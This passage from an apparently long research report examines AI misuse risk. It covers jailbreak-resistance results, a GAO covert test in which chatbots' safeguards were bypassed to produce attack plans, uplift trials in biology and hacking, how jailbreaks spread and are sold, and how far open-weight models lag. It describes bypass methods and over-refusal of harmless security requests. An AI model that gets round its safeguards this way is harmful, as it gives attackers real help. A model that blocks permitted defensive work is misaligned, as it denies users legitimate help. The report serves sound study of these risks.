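| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
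| Biology, severe risk | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate risk | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe risk | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These figures exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI had AI systems write the attacks to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. It also ran the test without the classifiers that protect its public products, so the low scores don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol's users could get help with biological weapons 90% of the time. There is some reason to think Astra's improvement is real, though. Half of the attacks came from a system OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the model had not simply learned to recognise its attacker.

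Even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who made 10 attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, and the ones in this test were unusually difficult, but the calculation shows why trained refusal needs other safeguards behind it. OpenAI ran a separate test in which the attacker could adapt over several exchanges and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

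OpenAI also attacked the whole system with its safeguards switched on. Jailbreaks for hacking from earlier reports no longer produced working attacks. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop attacks, and OpenAI says it added protections against them. Part of the search work on Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end AI chips. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. Someone still found the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

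Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. The second condition makes sense because a jailbreak that ruins the model's answers is of little use to an attacker. But OpenAI set the criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is.

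They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic require participants in their reward programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks to sign confidentiality agreements. Some of the most serious findings may therefore never become public. Social media, on the other hand, makes safeguards look easier to break than they are, because people post their successes and seldom mention the hours they spent on failed attempts.

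### The GAO covert test

Most of these tests relied on specialists, privileged access or purpose-built software. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, instead tested commercial chatbots covertly after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to look into malicious uses of AI. It completed its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), in October and made it public in November.

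After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It selected Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026 according to usage statistics. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labeled them with letters in the results, so readers can't tell which result belongs to which chatbot.

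All four chatbots produced detailed plans, each in less than 12 hours. In every case the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past them with common techniques. It then checked that the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO withheld the details that could help an attacker and shared its findings with the companies that asked for them.

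Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of protection. They also said they had made improvements since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged these assurances but concluded that the technology can be dangerous in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk to the country.

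The test is good evidence that people can get past safeguards on widely used products. GAO doesn't sell AI or safety testing, it used common methods, and it succeeded four times out of four. But GAO tested each chatbot only once, according to ABC News. If the true success rate were only 60%, four successes in a row would happen about one time in eight. The test also can't show which chatbot was weakest, because each faced only one scenario. GAO ran the test before Fable 5 and Astra came out, so it doesn't show how well their safeguards would have worked.

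GAO's result is consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in the Claude and GPT models it tested, because the two tests measured different things. GAO needed one successful plan and had hours to get it, while FAR.AI looked for a fixed attack that would work on at least three-quarters of a long list of requests. FAR.AI's five fields also did not include planning a physical attack on the grid. Someone who keeps trying for one harmful plan can still get it from a model that does well on FAR.AI's test.

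GAO's test doesn't show how much the chatbots would have helped an attacker. GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. GAO measured the hours, but the weeks or months are an estimate, because the test had no comparison group writing plans with an ordinary search engine. A plan is also only one part of an attack. The test therefore provides evidence about b in the formula but very little about s, the amount that the model's help adds to the chance of success.

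### The price in blocked harmless requests

A developer could defeat every jailbreak by making its model refuse everything, so a resistance score means little without a count of the harmless requests the safeguards block.

OpenAI reports that in tests by SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological attacks, Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

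This may seem a small price, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a biology question and 10 of them want to cause harm:

| Model | Harmful requests blocked (of 10) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 7 | About 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 8 | About 470 |

Before rounding, Astra's safeguards stop 1.7 more harmful requests and block about 370 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each additional harmful request stopped. The rate of 10 harmful requests in 10,000 is invented, and SecureBio's questions may be harder to classify than ordinary ones. Blocking that many harmless requests may well be worthwhile if the harmful ones could lead to a pandemic, but almost certainly isn't if the answers are already in a textbook.

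The safeguards hinder defenders most in computer security. Defenders often need to write a small program that exploits a flaw, to show that it is real and decide what to fix first. Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks of this kind under its normal safeguards, but 92% for users with Daybreak Blue, the access scheme for verified defenders. On authorised attacks to test a system's security, the corresponding figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A defender without verified access therefore loses most of the model's help with this work. OpenAI acknowledged before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants and might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

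Better technology can reduce the trade-off. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors across a broad range of topics and also refused fewer harmless ones. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-6 model, resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that this may be because it refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Stronger attacks can make the trade-off worse again. CNAS argues that developers often have to block more harmless requests to get the same level of safety against the newest attacks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

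### Are jailbreaks getting easier?

CNAS says that the new generation of attacks has made jailbreaks easier to find. The dated results give only partial support to this:

| Date | Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UK institute | Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes; over 7 hours | Universal jailbreaks of both |
| January 2026 | Red-teamers | Anthropic's defences | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
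| April 2026 | UK institute | GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Spring 2026 | GAO | Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini | Under 12 hours each | Attack plans from all four |
| June 2026 | UK institute | Claude Fable 5 | Hours; days for agent tasks | Jailbreak |
| July 2026 | FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $58; $278 | Universal jailbreaks of both |
| July 2026 | FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,500 combinations | No universal jailbreak |
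| September 2026 | Four private organisations | GPT-6 Astra | Not published | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

The UK institute's figures rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, then fell to six, with a better method of attack by the end. That looks more like a contest in which both sides keep improving than a steady decline in safeguards, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Someone who looked only at January and April would conclude that safeguards had collapsed, while someone who started with the 10-minute jailbreak and stopped at Astra would conclude that they had become much stronger.

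The differences between companies are clearer than any change over time. In July, two companies' models resisted every cheap attack that FAR.AI tried, and two others had dozens or hundreds of weaknesses. The type of harm also matters, since Grok's safeguards improved only in biology. Anyone who claims that jailbreaks are getting easier needs to specify which models, what kind of help and whose attacks they mean.

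The best-defended models have probably become harder to jailbreak with cheap, public methods since early 2025. Specialists can still jailbreak them, often within days. Davies expects both attackers and developers to keep improving and thinks developers are far from stopping dedicated attackers. CNAS recommends that US agencies meet model providers every month to track which side is ahead, since the lead has already switched more than once.

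Repeating the same test on each new model would give a better answer. FAR.AI plans to test major new models as they come out, but it will also update its attacks as methods improve, so a lower score next year could mean either weaker safeguards or a harder test.

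## Experiments on how much AI help adds to an attacker's ability

Uplift studies try to measure s, how much a model's help adds to a person's chance of success. Researchers have run several large ones since mid-2025. People with AI answered hard biology questions much better but were not clearly better at laboratory work. In hacking exercises, AI chatbots gave people little measurable help in 2025, but by April 2026 AI agents could do the same exercises almost alone.

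### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly split them into two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare how well they do.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. The security training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 that didn't. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams did much better with AI and less skilled teams did worse. But nobody assigned the teams at random, so the experienced teams with AI may already have been better hackers than those without it.

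Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, such as harmless work that needs similar skills or a written plan that nobody carries out. Ideally, they decide in advance what counts as success, and the graders don't know which volunteers had access to AI. A study estimates s by itself only if the models' safeguards are off; otherwise, the result also depends on b, the chance of getting past them.

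The comparison group determines what a study measures. If that group has ordinary internet access, the study measures how much AI adds to a search engine. Keeping the group free of AI now takes some effort because search engines put AI answers above their results, and a real attacker would have no reason to avoid those answers. Anthropic measures biological and chemical uplift against the tools available in 2023, which shows how much has changed since then but not how much its newest model adds beyond what rival models offer. A study of what a jailbreak adds would need a third kind of comparison group, with access to the best open-weight model.

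### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone, without written procedures, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

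The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

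The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore evidence against a very large effect but provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture (growing living cells in dishes), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,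 with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they planned.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. "In silico" means on a computer, so the work consisted of answering questions and writing code. Averages on four of the tests, for which 100% is a perfect score, show how much the effect varied:

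| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment design (coding) | 16.7% | 77.8% | No figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No figure |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large gain, and the interval is far from 1, which would mean no effect.

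The comparison with experts is less convincing. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than most people at getting useful answers. Ten of the 57 alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability but isn't random assignment.

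The study left the models' safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hindered misuse. However, this figure comes from what participants happened to write, and people don't always mention a refusal they got around. The models also date from the first half of 2025.

### Why the two results differ

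Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models don't explain the difference between their results. Chance probably doesn't fully explain it either, because the upper limit of the pooled laboratory estimate is 2.62, well below the three-and-a-half-fold gain on the computer tasks.

A more likely reason is that a model can complete a computer task by itself. A participant can copy its answer, and models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. In a laboratory, the participant still has to carry out the work after getting an answer, and a mistake can delay it by days. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and someone new to biology can't easily spot these errors.

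The two studies also counted success differently. The computer study scored each answer separately, while the laboratory trial's main measure required participants to complete three difficult tasks.

Long-Form Virology was the only test on which AI didn't help. For that test, the researchers had given both groups of participants the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other tests came from helping participants find the right information. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

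The laboratory result surprised many specialists. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), says several people lowered their estimates of current risk as a result. He also warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools. The trial cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran.

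A large effect in a laboratory would not raise the risk of an attack by the same multiple. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the formula for extra attacks, in which s is only one of four factors.

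### Biology trials with newer models

Early trials found no significant uplift from AI help. In a 2024 RAND study, for example, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without. Those models are far too old for the results to be much evidence about current ones.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial of an unreleased Amazon model, in which 527 people with little training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Gupta and colleagues found what they call material uplift only for radiological attacks. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the threshold in a retest.

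They counted a model as giving material uplift only if it improved at least one grade by a statistically significant amount, equal to 10% or more of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. A model could therefore give some help and still count as giving none. A standard this strict reduces false alarms, but it also makes a safety test more likely to miss a real danger. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work.

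In a trial reported in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. People who used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, averaged 4.3 critical errors. They did significantly better than a group that had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure.

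The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. Users of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for users of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model is unlikely to have been worse at biology. The difference could be due to chance, since each of these two groups had about ten people, or to scheduling, since Opus 4.5 users had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours of work.

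Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial. The AI company compared novices who used its Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. It concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial was small, one participant's unusual result strongly affected it, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Comparing two models also can't show how much either one helps beyond what a search engine provides.

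### Hacking: from chatbots to agents

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial of hacking from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack on a practice system. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

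AI made no statistically significant difference to most of the results, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the novices' gain came on the first few questions, so the models may have helped more with getting started than with finishing. Half of the people with AI also had a request refused because of safeguards, and 40% of those people needed at least three further attempts.

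A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents instead of people. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available to the public in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a program got stuck. Some human participants had failed the same challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

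This wasn't a trial with human participants, so it gives no direct estimate of uplift. But if an agent can do the whole job, a novice's chance of success approaches the agent's own. On these challenges, that means a novice's chance went from close to zero to close to one within a year. Real targets are harder because the practice systems had known weaknesses and nobody defending them, and real defenders can use the same agents.

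Once agents can work alone, tests of a model's own hacking skill become better evidence of how much it would help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, treats finding a software flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploitation into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

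The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after some of them got Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in free use of the model to look for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

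Newer models have already matched this level. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did at least as well on its hacking tests as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI had rated slightly above Mythos Preview.

### Does a jailbreak make the model worse?

Several of these studies used models with some or all of their safeguards removed. A real attacker may have to use a jailbreak, which can confuse the model or use up some of its effort. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Judging the quality of a bomb recipe is difficult, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

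Jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbroken one gets 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%. Accuracy is measured only on the questions that the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect it. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it. A jailbreak that usually gets past refusals therefore won't necessarily produce useful answers.

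That study used models from 2024, and the tax has since fallen for stronger ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic, most of them from experienced red-teamers. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. The strongest attack tested reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Even with an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

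Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and counted the best result from ten ways of asking. An attacker might not find the way that works best. The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test in which the model worked as an agent on a longer task, the average loss was 40%.

Small losses in accuracy can add up over many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole job about 60% of the time. A jailbreak that cuts its accuracy at each step by 7.7% would lower that to about 27%. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model never corrects its mistakes, though agents often correct theirs.

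Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That is sound advice for question answering, where jailbreaks reduce the best models' performance only slightly. On long tasks, the loss of capability may still protect people to some extent, but the evidence is one early experiment with a few jailbreaks.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Sceptics of AI uplift in biology argue that information was never the main obstacle. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and demonstration and can't easily put into words. For example, someone can read exactly how to grow cells and still contaminate every dish.

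The laboratory trial partly supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them. Over the eight weeks, the AI users also became less convinced that the models were helping them. Anthropic acknowledges that there would be a large gap between having even a perfect written procedure and carrying it out in a laboratory.

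But the pattern of failures doesn't fit the objection well. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Participants found assembling DNA much harder, partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and materials, which is a failure of information that better models could fix. On the other hand, the trial left out several real obstacles, since participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

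The main reply to the objection is that models can now coach a person through a problem, plan the work and carry out parts of it, as well as provide information. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can increasingly run biological design software on their own, which lets more people use it and lets experts test far more designs. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) supports part of this with tests in which models completed much of a protein design process. It does not yet measure how much this helps people with different levels of skill.

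The reply is convincing for hacking, because the work happens on a computer and RAND's agents did it with almost no human help. For biology, it applies to design and planning but not yet to the physical work. Even in design and planning, agents using Mythos Preview averaged four critical errors in Anthropic's virus task, about the same as the biologists who used the model. Automated laboratories could eventually remove part of the remaining barrier, but none of these trials tested that.

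Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. They would also start with some of the hands-on skill that beginners lack. This is hard to test. METR points out that trained scientists are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when a team is designing something new than when it is following a known procedure.

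## How bypass methods and capable models spread

People who can't defeat a frontier model's safeguards themselves can still get the help those safeguards block by copying a jailbreak that someone else found, or by waiting for an equally capable open-weight model and running it without safeguards. Researchers have measured how fast jailbreaks spread and how long open-weight models take to catch up. The best data on the spread of jailbreaks are from 2023, and the estimates for open-weight models run to December 2026.

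### How people shared jailbreaks in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts, the texts that users give a model, from December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. They took them from three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

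Most people who shared jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 79% did so only once. But the users of 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4.

To trace copying, Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters, about nine in ten of them small. On average, a small cluster appeared in two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while a larger one reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the jailbreaks that work and soon forget the rest.

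Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The most widely shared cluster began on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Another cluster spread much more slowly, taking 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. The delay may have been deliberate, because Discord users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

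The 23-day average includes only jailbreaks that eventually reached a website, so it misses any that a group kept entirely private. Secrecy limits how many people have a jailbreak, but it may also keep the jailbreak working longer, since a provider can't easily fix something it hasn't seen.

Developers didn't always fix jailbreaks quickly after they became public. Five jailbreaks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer more than 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also worked on other developers' models, so people often didn't need a new method for each model.

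Those success rates are too old to describe today's best-defended models, but FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 showed that public methods still work against models with weaker defenses.

### How quickly defences go out of date

Providers fix jailbreaks, but a fix can block particular wordings better than the ideas behind them. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But lightly rewording the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

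*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies how changes in jailbreaks affect a classifier. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all from February to December 2023. Some of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, and others from archived copies of a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, the researchers sampled jailbreaks in proportion to their votes, so the mix changed as users' favourites did.

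When a detector was trained only on the first month of data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it weekly cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with the detector set to flag only one harmless request in 1,000 by mistake. Nobody had to label the new prompts by hand, because the detector learned from its own earlier judgements.

This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. A detector that learns from its own judgements can't learn much from a completely new kind of attack that it fails to recognise. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, which checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions it should refuse. The second system missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new ones that the first missed.

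Real attackers are probably harder to keep up with than those in the study. It assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and it left out automated attacks and attacks spread over several exchanges. The UK institute's strongest attacks in 2026 were automated, and a provider facing those can't count on attacks changing as slowly as they did in 2023.

### Selling access to a bypass

Jailbreaks became easier to copy towards the end of 2023. From September, websites supplied more than 75% of newly shared jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues attribute this to people offering a jailbreak and a model together as a service. People then used Reddit and Discord more for advertising. Jailbreaks also appeared in underground services that misused public models.

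Customers of a jailbreak service don't have to find a jailbreak, understand it or reword it after an update. The seller does that work and has a reason to keep the method secret so that it keeps working. Such services could spread a bypass to people with very little skill even if the prompt never becomes public.

When someone resells another company's model, the provider can cut off all of the seller's customers at once by closing the seller's account. Sellers who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't have this problem, so criminal services need jailbreaks less as open-weight models improve.

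### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers usually measure the gap by giving an open-weight model a score and finding out when a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer, first did as well:

Lag at release = date the weights became public − date a closed model first reached that score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to a general index, made by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best one on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

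The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, so these figures don't show a steady trend.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures hacking ability with a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That puts it between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April, which were six to seven months old when Lee and Barry published in mid-October. By then, the best closed models had reached 171.

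Several other groups have made estimates:

- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's general index and averaged the gap since January.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by the UK's AI Security Institute.
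- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task open and closed models can complete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open models.

| Estimate | Date | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
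| AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking skill of two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking skill | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

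### Why the estimates differ

CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was less far behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Its hacking skill matched a closed model from February 2026, while its general ability matched one from December 2025. Comparing Raschka's three months with Lee and Barry's six to seven would instead suggest that open-weight models lag further in hacking.

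Timing accounts for part of the difference. Lee and Barry measured the gap in October, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. GLM-5.3's lag in hacking would be roughly four to five months if counted only to its announcement.

The gap between open-weight models and the best models also depends on the kind of test. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a practice network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer practice networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to 10 months, so open-weight models were catching up on its tests.

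All of these figures are less precise than they look. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' hacking scores come from only a few tests. Tests that are too easy can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview looked similar on several hacking tests because both were close to the maximum score. Harder tests then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws.

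Public release dates don't show when a company first had a capability. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a model, while Z.ai probably takes days. The American companies' technical lead is therefore probably longer than the gap between public releases. But an unreleased capability gives outside defenders no head start unless the company shares it or warns them.

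Raschka also measures backwards from each open-weight model, whereas defenders want to know how long a new closed model will stay ahead. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat its general score 148 days later. If no other open-weight model did so sooner, only closed models offered Fable 5's level of capability for nearly five months, even though Kimi was only 64 days behind a newer model at its release.

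A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models catch up in hacking within four to seven months, which would end the period of restricted access even if no jailbreak had already done so. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within months, scoring two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

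### Removing safeguards from an open-weight model

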